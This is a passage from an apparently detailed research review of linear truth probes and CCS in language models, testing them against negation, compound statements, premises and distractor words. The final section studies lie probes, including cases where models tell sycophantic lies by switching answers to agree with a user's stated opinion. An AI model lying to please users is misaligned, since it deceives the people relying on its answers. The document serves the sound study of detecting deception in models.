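Most of these experiments used models that are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 from 2024. Poulis and colleagues tested models with up to about 9 billion parameters, and Bao and colleagues tested models with up to 70 billion. Bao and colleagues expected highly capable models to have a consistent truth direction, but acknowledged that they hadn't tested this on models such as GPT-4.

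Results from somewhat newer models are mostly encouraging. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025), whose models include the 4- and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, reports that negating statements had no effect on the AUROC of linear or nonlinear probes. Negation noticeably hurt performance when the models were instead asked for the probability that a statement was true. The stable AUROC would be strong evidence for a general truth direction if the probes had been trained only on affirmative statements, but a probe also trained on negated statements would be expected to do well anyway.

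*Social Priors* (2026) fitted t_G in Qwen3-32B, using city statements, Spanish translations and the negations of both. The direction separated true from false statements perfectly within each polarity. The study then applied the direction unchanged to 15 models and 200 held-out statements, with AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00. This shows that a general direction can be accurate in a newer model and remain accurate after fine-tuning. But because the training data contained both polarities, it doesn't show whether a probe trained only on affirmative statements would still invert in Qwen3-32B.

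Newer models can also fail. Apertus 1.5 is newer than any of the Llama models tested here, but its base version produced one of the clearest inversions, at a depth where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had none.

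## What do conjunctions and disjunctions test that negation does not?

Conjunctions and disjunctions test whether a probe responds to a whole statement or only to part of it. Negation can't expose a probe that follows only the last claim in a sentence, because a negated statement such as "Paris is not in Japan" makes a single claim. A two-clause statement can reveal this flaw because the statement's truth depends on both clauses and on the word that joins them.

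Marks and Tegmark's two-clause city statements follow two templates, "It is the case both that … and that …" and "It is the case either that … or that …". If the clauses were independent and each were true half of the time, only a quarter of the conjunctions would be true. For half of the conjunctions to be true, each clause must be true with probability p, where p² = 1/2, so p is about 0.707. A disjunction is false only when both clauses are false, so for half of the disjunctions to be true, (1 − p)² must equal 1/2, which makes p about 0.293. Marks and Tegmark used these probabilities.

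| First clause | Last clause | Share of conjunctions | "Both … and" | Share of disjunctions | "Either … or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 50.0% | True | 8.6% | True |
| True | False | 20.7% | False | 20.7% | True |
| False | True | 20.7% | False | 20.7% | True |
| False | False | 8.6% | False | 50.0% | False |

Suppose a probe tracks only whether the last clause is true. It errs on conjunctions only when the first clause is false and the last is true, and on disjunctions only when the first is true and the last is false, so its accuracy is 79.3% on both. A researcher could easily mistake this for successful transfer, although the probe ignores the first clause.

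### Which shortcuts does each form expose?

The table below gives the AUROC that a probe would have if it followed one property perfectly.

| Property the probe follows | Conjunctions | Disjunctions |
|---|---|---|
| The last clause is true | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| At least one clause is true | 0.59 | 1 |
| No clause is false | 1 | 0.59 |
| The number of true clauses | 1 | 1 |

In affirmative statements about cities, at least one clause is true exactly when the sentence mentions an associated pair. Conjunctions can expose a probe that tracks this property instead of truth, because a conjunction with only one true clause has the property but is false. Disjunctions can't expose such a probe, because a disjunction is true exactly when it has the property.

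Only disjunctions can distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks "contains no false claim", because a disjunction can be true when one of its claims is false. The two properties agree for all single statements, affirmative or negated, and for all conjunctions. A probe trained on single statements could easily learn the wrong one, because its training data includes no true statement that contains a false claim.

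Neither conjunctions nor disjunctions reveal whether a probe is just counting true clauses. True conjunctions have two true clauses and false ones have at most one, while true disjunctions have at least one and false ones have none. A probe that adds up word associations would therefore have a perfect AUROC on each dataset, although it would rank false negated statements above true ones. Pooling the two datasets would lower its AUROC only to 0.91. A sharper check compares statements that differ only in how they join the same clauses. "Either Paris is in France or Tokyo is in Peru" is true, and the version with "both … and" is false, but a probe that counts true clauses gives them the same score.

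### Why report all four rows?

However the conjunctions are sampled, a probe can reach an AUROC of at least 0.75 by tracking whether a single clause is true. Every false conjunction has a false clause, so either the first clause or the last must be false in at least half of the false conjunctions, and the probe can track that one. The same reasoning applies to disjunctions, with true and false swapped.

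Researchers can solve this by reporting the share of statements that the probe labels true in each row of the truth table. On conjunctions, a truth probe should label a statement true only when both clauses are true. A probe that tracks the last clause will also label statements true when only that clause is true, and one that tracks "at least one clause is true" will label every statement true except those with two false clauses. Marks and Tegmark's 1,500 conjunctions should include about 310 statements in which only the first clause is true, 310 in which only the last is true, and 130 in which both are false, which is enough to tell these patterns apart.

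A new linear probe trained on compound statements can also compute "and" and "or" itself. Let a and b be 1 when the first and last clauses are true, and let c be 1 for "or" and 0 for "and". The rule a + b + c > 1.5 then classifies all eight cases correctly. If the activations hold the truth of each clause and the connective separately, the probe can succeed even if the model never combined them. Putting "It is not the case that" before half of the statements would prevent this, because the target would then involve an XOR, which a linear probe cannot compute from those separate features.

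### Results for two-clause statements

Bao and colleagues trained their four kinds of probe on single statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions of affirmative statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on both forms. The probes did worse on disjunctions than on conjunctions for animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish translations.

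Bao and colleagues suggested that disjunctions are harder for the model to interpret. The probes could also be partly tracking whether a statement contains no false claim, which would lower their scores only on disjunctions. The pass mark of 0.5 can't distinguish these explanations, since every shortcut in the table above would pass. Bao and colleagues did remove one difference in wording. The disjunctions they took from Bürger and colleagues used a pronoun for the second subject, so they replaced it with the full subject, as in the conjunctions.

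Disjunctions have also given poor results in other work. *How well do truth probes generalise* describes about 1,500 probes trained on 18 datasets using Llama-2-13b-chat. Those trained on city conjunctions transferred surprisingly well to other datasets. A co-author of *The Geometry of Truth* commented that the disjunction dataset had never transferred well and that the reason was unclear. The commenter guessed that conjunctions might help a probe separate truth from factual recall. But the comparison favoured conjunctions, because the experiment merged other city statements with their negations, which the commenter thought had made transfer worse. The experiment didn't merge the disjunctions either, so merging can't explain their poor results.

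*CCS on compound sentences* reports a similar gap for CCS, a label-free method that requires opposite answers on contrast pairs. The experiment combined pairs of answers to TruthfulQA questions. The table compares the accuracy of CCS probes trained only on single answers with that of random probes.

| Test answers | CCS, Llama 2 70B | Random, Llama 2 70B | CCS, Llama 3 70B | Random, Llama 3 70B |
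|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 75.9% | 60.2% | 75.9% | 65.4% |
| Joined by "and" | 74.8% | 58.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Joined by "or" | 63.8% | 56.4% | 61.0% | 55.1% |

Probes trained on single answers transferred almost completely to "and" in both models. The reverse failed in Llama 2, where probes trained on "and" scored 60.5% on single answers, about the same as random probes. Logistic regression, trained with labels on each form, reached about 97% on all three forms. The activations therefore contained enough information to classify the disjunctions, though the probe itself may have combined the information about the separate answers.

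The post attributes the weak results for "or" to the word's two meanings. An exclusive "or" is false when both clauses are true, but the dataset labels such statements true. This explanation works only if the dataset contains many disjunctions with two true clauses. With Marks and Tegmark's proportions, a probe that followed the exclusive meaning perfectly would still be right 91% of the time. Disjunctions with two true clauses would have to make up nearly 30% of the dataset to lower a probe's accuracy from 76% to 61%.

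The post also proposes training CCS on compound sentences by requiring the probability of "A and B" to equal the probability of A times that of B. That rule holds only for independent claims, and two answers to the same question are usually related.

Wording alone barely predicts whether the statements in these datasets are true. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers on the words and letter sequences of Marks and Tegmark's statements, without using a language model. They reached 56% accuracy on conjunctions and 53% on disjunctions, close to chance. But a probe can also use the model's knowledge of which cities are in which countries, and the truth of just one clause is enough to reach 79%. A probe's score on these datasets should therefore be compared with 79%, not only with Garg's baseline or with 50%.

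### From two cities to five

Poulis and colleagues extended the test from joining facts to counting them. Their simplest counting statements list two cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". This is in effect a conjunction, because it is true when both cities are in France. A harder version lists five cities, and the hardest lists six and gives counts for two countries.

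At layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on single city statements transferred well to conjunctions but much less well to the longer lists. Training on the two-city counting statements didn't help much, giving an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city statements, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city statements.

The two-city probe may have learned to track whether every listed city is in the named country, which would explain the low score. A list of five cities from several countries almost never meets that condition, whether or not the stated count is right. Poulis and colleagues argued that the model's lack of capability can't explain the failure, since a probe trained on the longer lists could classify them. That argument applies to the gap between 0.57 and 0.82, but not to the gap between 0.82 and a perfect score. The model may miscount some lists, or it may store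 the answer at another token or in a form that a linear probe can't use. Comparing the probe's errors with the model's own answers would help distinguish these possibilities, but Poulis and colleagues left that for future work.

The 0.82 still suggests that the model has done at least part of the work of judging a count, which requires comparing the stated number with the actual one. A linear probe can't check whether two numbers are equal if the activations only hold each number separately. With two possible numbers, for example, "equal" is the opposite of XOR, which a linear probe can't compute. But a linear probe can combine the clauses of a conjunction itself, so if a new linear probe fails on conjunctions, the activations probably don't clearly hold the truth of both clauses.

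Longer lists also make longer sentences, and Poulis and colleagues couldn't rule out an effect of length. But when they trained and tested probes on lists of each length, the scores dropped from two cities to three and barely changed from three to five. Length alone would more likely produce a gradual decline. The share of variation in the activations that the truth direction accounted for also fell, from 29% for conjunctions to 3% for two-city counting and 1% for five-city counting. Probes transferred poorly to the harder counting statements in all four models tested.

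Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes trained on equations with two operations, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48", had AUROCs below 0.65 on equations with three.

A failure on any of these complex forms can come from the probe or from the model, as with inversions in early layers. Training a new probe on the complex form shows how much of the failure better training data can remove, but either the probe or the model could still cause the rest.

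### When a statement depends on an earlier one

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied logical relations between sentences rather than within one. They gave models a premise followed by a claim that the premise supported or contradicted. In one example, the question is whether New York's shortest day falls in December or June. The prompt describes premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" as correct or incorrect, and proposes an answer. The probe estimates the probability that the proposed answer is right.

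The table shows the average probabilities from logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B for these science questions. With no premises, the average was 0.50.

| Premises | Training data | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called correct | Without premises | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Called incorrect | Without premises | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Called correct | With premises | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Called incorrect | With premises | 0.60 | 0.40 |

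Premises moved the probabilities in the right direction, even for the probe trained without them. But premises described as incorrect also slightly raised the probability of the right answer. The model may have relied on stored information that the premises were true, or the probe may have responded to related words in the premise and the answer.

Schouten and colleagues defined one error score for premises that move the probability in the wrong direction and four for inconsistency. They divided each inconsistency by the premise effect, which is how much the real premise changes the probability when the prompt labels it correct. An inconsistency score of 1 therefore means that the inconsistency is as large as the premise effect.

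| Score | What counts as an error | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Random characters in place of the premise change the probability | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| E2 | An unrelated premise changes the probability | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| E3 | A premise called incorrect moves the probability the same way as one called correct | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| E4 | The probability differs depending on whether the prompt calls the premise correct or incorrect | 1.36 | 1.16 |

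E3 should be zero for a model that treats what the text asserts as true, and E4 should be zero for a model that relies on its own assessment of the premise. The two scores always add up to at least 1, so no probe can score zero on both. The low E3 and high E4 here suggest that the probes mostly followed the text. In OLMo-7B, instruction tuning strengthened this tendency in the later layers.

More worryingly, for the probe trained without premises, random characters changed the probability about as much as a real premise did. The size of this effect is uncertain because the ratio of the two changes becomes very large when the real premise has little effect, though Schouten and colleagues limited the influence of such cases by trimming extreme values.

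Both the probe and the model seem to contribute to this error. Training with premises roughly halved E1, which suggests the probe is partly responsible. But when Schouten and colleagues used the model's own probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" instead of a probe, E1 was 0.96 and E2 was 0.90, so the model's answers also shifted with irrelevant text.

The second dataset, SNLI, contains claims about pictures that the model can't see. A logistic regression probe trained without premises gave supported claims an average probability of 0.67 when the prompt described the premise as correct and 0.71 when the prompt described it as incorrect. The higher probability after the denial isn't justified whether one accepts the prompt's verdict on the premise or ignores it. The claim alone also often reveals the label, which is a known flaw of SNLI. One probe reached 63% accuracy on SNLI while barely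 responding to the premises.

In Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues then moved the activations of premises called correct towards "false" along the probes' directions. The probability of supported answers fell by at most about ten percentage points, and the probability of contradicted answers rose. This suggests that the model uses these directions when it relates one statement to another. The result doesn't explain the remaining inconsistencies. They thought these could arise because the model represents part of the context as false, misjudges how the sentences are related, or both.

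## Does putting negation into the training data fix the probe?

Adding negated statements to the training data usually makes a truth probe more accurate on them, but it doesn't guarantee that the probe tracks truth. Researchers have trained probes on negated statements both with truth labels and, using CCS, without them.

With labels, the benefit depends on how many negated statements the data contain. In the two-direction account, if a share r of the training statements is negated, a mass-mean probe has the direction

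w = 2t_G + 2(1 − 2r)t_P

Balanced training data remove t_P from the probe's direction, but a few negations remove little of it. About 3% of the statements in Levinstein and Herrmann's mixed training data were negated, which would remove only about 7% of t_P. This figure is a rough guide because their probe was a neural network. If t_P is perpendicular to t_G and twice as long, more than 37.5% of the data must be negated before a mass-mean probe ranks true negated statements above false ones. Logistic regression may need fewer negated statements because it gives more weight to statements it gets wrong. TTPD also needs fewer.

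### What Marks and Tegmark's probes gained

Marks and Tegmark compared probes trained on cities alone with probes trained on both cities and neg_cities. They used three training methods (logistic regression, mass-mean and CCS) on three sizes of LLaMA-2, and tested each probe on datasets outside its training data. Adding the negations raised average accuracy, mostly through better accuracy on neg_sp_en_trans, the negated Spanish translations. Training on negated city statements therefore helped the probes with negated translations, but helped little with other kinds of statement.

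Training on larger_than and smaller_than together also gave higher average accuracy than training on larger_than alone. Neither dataset contains "not", and most of the test statements look nothing like number comparisons. The gain probably comes from cancelling an unwanted feature, such as whether the first number is larger. A probe that relies on that feature misclassifies half of the combined training statements.

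In the two larger models, probes trained on both number datasets correctly classified more than 95% of the affirmative Spanish translations, regardless of training method. This transfer is impressive, but a probe that tracks text probability also does well on these translations. One exception to the general improvement was that mass-mean probes trained on cities and neg_cities performed poorly in LLaMA-2-70B, which Marks and Tegmark couldn't explain.

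### Does the model use the direction?

A probe's accuracy shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along each probe's direction and measured how the model's answers changed.

They gave the model two solved examples, one true and one false, followed by a new statement about a Spanish word. They recorded the probability of the answer "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", which we can call D. Then they ran the model again and added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the statement. They scaled this shift so that, according to the probe, it would turn the average false training statement into the average true one. For false statements, the effect is

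effect = (D for false statements after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones. If the shift raises the false statements' average to 0.1, the effect is 0.7/1.4, or 0.5. An effect of 0 means the answers didn't change, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The effect for true statements is calculated the same way, except that the direction is subtracted.

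The table shows the effects for mass-mean probes.

| Training data | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| cities + neg_cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| larger_than | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| larger_than + smaller_than | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| likely | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

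Adding negations to the city data strengthened the effect in both models. Adding smaller_than to larger_than weakened it sharply in LLaMA-2-13B, even though doing so made probes more accurate on the Spanish translations. The logistic regression effects in that model also fell, from 0.28 and 0.27 to 0.07 and 0.13. In LLaMA-2-70B, the mass-mean effects hardly changed.

### Better classification, weaker effect

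Marks and Tegmark called this conflict surprising and left it unexplained. The two-direction account partly explains it. The shift learned from larger_than alone is 2(t_G + t_P), and the shift learned from both number datasets is 2t_G. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separate in opposite directions in the two datasets, so t_P is longer than t_G and removing it leaves a short shift. If the cosine between the two datasets' axes were −0.6, for example, the new shift would be 45% as long as the old one. A direction's length doesn't affect how a probe ranks statements, so the ranking can improve even when the shift affects the model less. In LLaMA-2-70B, the axes are aligned, so t_P is short and removing it should change little, as the table shows.

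If the effects of the two parts roughly add up, this account implies that t_P also pushed the model towards "TRUE" in its answers about Spanish words, since removing t_P would otherwise not have weakened the effect. This is awkward because t_P reverses between "larger" and "smaller", so it can't be truth.

Probes trained on the likely dataset track text probability, and their results also suggest that a direction can change the model's answers without representing truth. In LLaMA-2-13B, shifting activations along the mass-mean probe's direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54. Marks and Tegmark suggested this might be because truth and probability correlate so strongly in the Spanish translations. Repeating the causal test on negated translations would help tell the two apart, because a truth direction should still push the answers towards "TRUE" there and a probability direction shouldn't.

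A weak effect is also hard to interpret. For probes trained on cities, logistic regression had effects of 0.13 and 0.19 in LLaMA-2-13B, far below the mass-mean probe's, although probes from the different methods had very similar accuracy on the translations. Marks and Tegmark concluded that mass-mean directions are more involved in the model's answers. But their scaling also gives logistic regression a shorter shift. If its direction is 60 degrees from the difference of means, its shift is half as long as the mass-mean probe's. Comparing shifts of equal length would test whether the weaker effect comes from the direction or from the shorter shift.

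Later work also found that how well a direction classifies statements may not match its causal effect on the model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that shifting a model along most domain-specific truth directions made its answers to factual questions more truthful, while shifting it along the general direction made them less truthful. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* found that TTPD's direction had a strong effect on the model but generalised poorly as a classifier. A causal test and a test on transformed statements therefore can't replace each other.

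### Training on 41 datasets

If adding one dataset can stop a probe from tracking an unwanted feature, adding many varied datasets might stop it from tracking many such features. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on 41 datasets of correct and incorrect answers, then tested them on eight others from three kinds of task absent from the training data. The probes used the outputs of selected attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat.

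| Method | Average accuracy on the eight test datasets |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, trained on TruthfulQA only | 54.4% |
| Mass-mean, trained on TruthfulQA only | 50.7% |
| Logistic regression, trained on 41 datasets | 69.2% |
| Mass-mean, trained on 41 datasets | 70.5% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 64.8% |

Using more datasets helped much more than using more examples from each one, and ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. This makes sense if each dataset contributes the same truth direction plus an unwanted part of its own. When the unwanted parts are independent and similar in size, averaging over 41 datasets makes them about 6.4 times smaller (the square root of 41). Extra examples from the same dataset don't shrink that dataset's unwanted part.

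Averaging can't remove a confound that all the datasets share. Liu and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo to write false answers for datasets that supplied only correct ones, so a probe could partly learn to recognise text by these models. This can't explain the whole result, because the mass-mean probe averaged 68% on the three sentence-completion datasets, which come with their own wrong answers. But a probe with about 70% accuracy makes many errors, and none of the eight test datasets isolates negation, so the result doesn't show whether a varied training set prevents inversion.

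### Using negation instead of labels

All of these probes need statements that people can label. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced CCS, which needs no labels and was meant to find the truth even when people can't tell whether a model's answer is right.

CCS starts with contrast pairs. For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", one text, x⁺, answers "Yes" and the other, x⁻, answers "No". A probe p assigns each text a probability of being true. Training then minimises the sum of two penalties, averaged over all pairs:

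consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency loss makes the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow a probe to output 0.5 every time, so the confidence loss pushes the lower probability in each pair towards 0. The table shows the losses for four possible probes on the Paris statements. Each cell in the middle columns gives the output for the affirmative statement and then for its negation.

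| What the probe tracks | Paris is / is not in France | Paris is / is not in Japan | Consistency loss | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing (always 0.5) | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Word association | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Absence of "not" | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0 |

CCS therefore rules out word association, the confound that causes inversions in probes trained on affirmative statements. But a probe that only detects "not" has the same perfect loss as a truth probe. The negation detector labels every affirmative statement true and every negated one false, which gives 50% accuracy on balanced data.

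The loss also doesn't determine which of the two groups contains the true statements. When reporting results, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%. They proposed using conjunctions to decide without labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one of them must be false, so their conjunction is false too. The probe should then put the conjunction in the group of false statements, which identifies that group, provided the model and the probe both handle "and".

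CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. It did worse on a sixth model, GPT-J, at 61.7%. GPT-J was the only one of the six built solely to continue text from left to right, as the Llama models are.

### A probe that only detects "not"

Burns and colleagues anticipated the problem of a probe that detects which answer a text contains. Before training, they subtracted the average activation of each group from that group's members:

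φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

Here φ is the original activation, and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages for the two groups. Both groups then average zero. A linear probe therefore gives them the same average score before the final σ, so it can't do well by giving every affirmative statement a high score and every negated one a low score.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA 30B with simple sentences and their negations, made from the scientific facts and company statements. They normalised the activations by subtracting the averages and dividing by the standard deviations. The table gives the results for a probe with one hidden layer of 100 units.

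| Layer (of 60) | Total loss | Accuracy | Mean output, affirmative | Mean output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 0.502 | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 0.568 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 0.552 | 0.968 | 0.035 |

The losses are close to zero, but the accuracies are close to the 50% minimum. About half of the statements in each group were true, so a probe that tracked truth would have had a mean output of about 0.5 on each. At the last layer, the means were 0.968 and 0.035, which shows that the probe had mostly learned to detect negation. Its accuracy of 0.552 may not reflect any ability to detect truth, since a probe that labels every affirmative statement true scores above 50% if slightly more than half of those statements are true.

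At layer 52 the probe learned a different distinction. Its low loss means that most of its outputs were close to 0 or 1, so a mean of 0.389 implies that it classified roughly 39% of the affirmative statements as true. Its accuracy was 0.502, so this classification had almost nothing to do with whether the statements were true.

The type of probe may explain why normalisation failed here. Normalisation gives the two groups equal averages, which limits how well a linear probe can tell them apart, but a neural network can use other differences, such as how the numbers in an activation vary together. Marks and Tegmark trained linear CCS probes on their cleaner pairs, and in the larger LLaMA-2 models these generalised about as well as probes trained with labels. The models, layers and statements also differed, so this comparison can't show that using a neural network caused the failure. Levinstein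 and Herrmann expected that a better normalisation could be found but doubted that it would be enough, since many properties besides truth satisfy the same consistency conditions.

### "Banana" and "Shed"

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved a general version of this objection. Suppose h is any yes-or-no feature of the questions, and a probe outputs h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻. The outputs in each pair add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both losses are zero, and the probe classifies each question by h. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can produce these outputs, or that training will find such a probe. Both depend on the model's activations, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments.

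In its best-known experiment, "Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" makes contrast pairs from film reviews by ending one copy of each review with the claim that its sentiment is "positive" and the other with the claim that it is "negative". It adds the word "Banana" to both texts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both texts in the rest. It then trains CCS probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, starting from 50 different sets of random weights.

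CCS classified the reviews accurately without the extra words, but adding them reduced its accuracy on sentiment to chance, and many of the probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. Two other methods that don't use labels, principal component analysis and k-means (which sorts data into clusters), also mostly grouped the reviews by the random words. Logistic regression with labels still worked, so the activations still contained information about sentiment.

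At first sight, CCS should have rejected this feature. Both members of a pair end with the same word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives them the same output and has a high consistency loss. But the XOR of the word and the label has zero loss:

| | Text says "positive" | Text says "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Text ends with "Banana" | 1 | 0 |
| Text ends with "Shed" | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a contrast pair, and its outputs add up to 1. To classify a review, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which gives 1 for every "Banana" pair and 0 for every "Shed" pair. As the columns show, the XOR averages 0.5 among both the "positive" and the "negative" texts, so normalisation, which subtracts each group's average, leaves the difference between the XOR's two values unchanged. A linear probe can then learn the XOR if the model represents it along its own direction. Marks found such directions for the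 XORs of several arbitrary pairs of features.

Stronger normalisation that removed every XOR involving the label would also remove truth, because truth has the same form in this experiment. If a favourable review replaces "Banana" and an unfavourable one replaces "Shed", the table shows whether each text's claim is true. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes clustering the activations first and normalising each cluster separately. If the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", this removes the unwanted XOR and leaves sentiment. But if they correspond to favourable and unfavourable reviews, it removes the feature the researcher wants, and without labels it would be hard to tell which had happened.

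Changing the loss is not an easier fix. Schouten and colleagues proposed a variant of CCS that makes the two activations in each pair mirror images of each other. It trained more stably than CCS and gave similar results. However, after normalisation the "Banana" XOR takes opposite values in the two members of a pair, so it can satisfy the mirror condition too.

Real datasets don't contain random words like these, so Farquhar and colleagues also tried a more natural distraction. They added the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", chosen independently of what the review said. The methods trained without labels then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues warned that the probes might be tracking only whether the word in her opinion matched the label, rather than the opinion itself.

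These failures depend on which feature is most prominent in the activations. On a topic-classification dataset, the correct answer was more prominent than "Banana" or "Shed", and the methods other than CCS mostly found it. The random words also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions. CCS and principal component analysis agreed more often than their accuracies would predict, even though principal component analysis does not use the consistency conditions. This suggests that CCS works largely because of the contrast pairs and the prominence of truth in them, and less because of the logic in its loss.

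### Keeping some transformations for the test

Once negation is part of the training, it is no longer an independent test. Training has already selected for probes that do well on negated statements, so they should score well on more of them whether they have found truth or another feature that fits both affirmative and negated statements. This is especially clear for CCS. Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes had consistency losses of 0.01 or less, so they would easily have passed the earlier check that a probe's probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 1, but their accuracy was close to chance.

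Once a probe has been trained on negated statements, negated statements about new topics are only a partly independent test. If a probe trained on cities and neg_cities succeeds on negated Spanish translations, that shows it can handle "not" with new vocabulary, but not that it can handle a new transformation. Negation is a more independent test for the probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on larger_than and smaller_than, because "not" didn't appear in their training data.

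Researchers can split transformations as they split statements, training on some and holding out others for the final test. For example, a probe trained on negations can be tested on disjunctions or on statements in another language. If it fails on disjunctions and the researchers add them to the training data, the next version needs a different test. Conjunctions also can't serve as a held-out test if researchers used them to decide which CCS group is true.

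Training on negations involves a trade-off between building a good probe and learning what it tracks. It makes sense to include negations when the goal is a working probe, but a probe trained without them, like those of Poulis and colleagues, gives better evidence about the model if it passes a negation test.

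## Do such tests work for lying, harm and sentiment?

Such tests can work for lying, harm and sentiment, but only if the researcher knows how the transformation changes the label. Logic determines that change for truth, but not for these concepts. "I did not delete the file" is honest if the agent saying it left the file alone, and a lie if the agent knowingly deleted it. "Do not mix bleach and ammonia" is a safety warning, but it still mentions the dangerous mixture. A film that is "not good" may be mediocre rather than bad.

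Researchers should therefore set the expected label of every test sentence before looking at the probe's output. Otherwise they can easily excuse a bad score by changing what counts as a lie or as harm.

### When is a false statement a lie?

Whether a statement is a lie depends on the speaker's beliefs and aims as well as on the facts, so tests of lie probes often change the context instead of the sentence. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues did this in a condition called expectation-inverted lying. They put true and false statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset after the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". They labelled the false statements honest, because the user had asked for them, and the true statements lies, because they violated the user's expectation.

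Other researchers would label the same texts differently. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a response that contradicts the model's default belief, which they establish by asking the model the same question five times when it has no incentive to lie. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, pointed out in 2026 that the traditional philosophical definition also requires that the speaker intend the listener to believe the falsehood. The table assumes that the model knows the facts.

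| Request | Statement | Label by user's expectation | Label by default belief | Traditional definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please tell me a fact" | True | Honest | Honest | Not a lie |
| "Please tell me a fact" | False | Lie | Lie | Lie, if meant to be believed |
| "Pretend you're a dishonest person …" | True | Lie | Honest | Not a lie |
| "Pretend you're a dishonest person …" | False | Honest | Lie | Not a lie |

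Ying and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.3-70B activations, averaged over the tokens of each response. Their ordinary datasets cover definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth. Probes trained on any one of these kinds transferred well to the others but had AUROCs of only about 0.55 on expectation-inverted and sycophantic lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary datasets.

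If that last probe had tracked only truth, it would have learned from the reversed labels to treat false statements as honest, and its AUROC would have been close to 0. If it had tracked honesty as Ying and colleagues define it, the AUROC would have been close to 1. Its actual AUROC was closer to 0. But reversing the training labels reverses the probe, so a researcher using the default-belief definition would have obtained 0.72 from the same activations and might have called it a moderate success.

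A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues concluded that general truth directions exist even when probes trained on one dataset miss them. Compliance with the user's request would also fit much of these data. A true statement complies with "Please tell me a fact", and a false one complies with the request to act dishonestly, so compliance matches the honest label in both settings.

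### Lies that agree with the user

Compliance alone can't explain success on the sycophancy dataset. To build it, Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions. They then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert user who stated an answer. In the lying examples, the user named a different answer and the model switched to it. In the honest examples, the user named the model's original answer and the model kept it. The model agrees with the user in both, so agreement doesn't reveal the label. (A linear probe trained on all the datasets could still add a direction for sycophancy to one for compliance.)

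The label is also harder to dispute here, because the lie contradicts the model's own earlier answer. The definition of lying is therefore a less likely explanation for the poor transfer, which may come partly from the format. The responses have the form "I believe the best answer is (D)", so the falsehood depends on a single letter. In the ordinary datasets, some false statements are made by adding "not" to a true one. A probe that learned to treat "not" as a sign of falsehood could not use that cue on these answers.

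But format can't easily explain why results differ between the base and chat versions of the same model. Probes trained on four of the ordinary kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Ying and colleagues inferred that fine-tuning moves sycophantic lying away from other falsehoods. In two Qwen models, the same difference appeared only when they penalised large probe weights more heavily.

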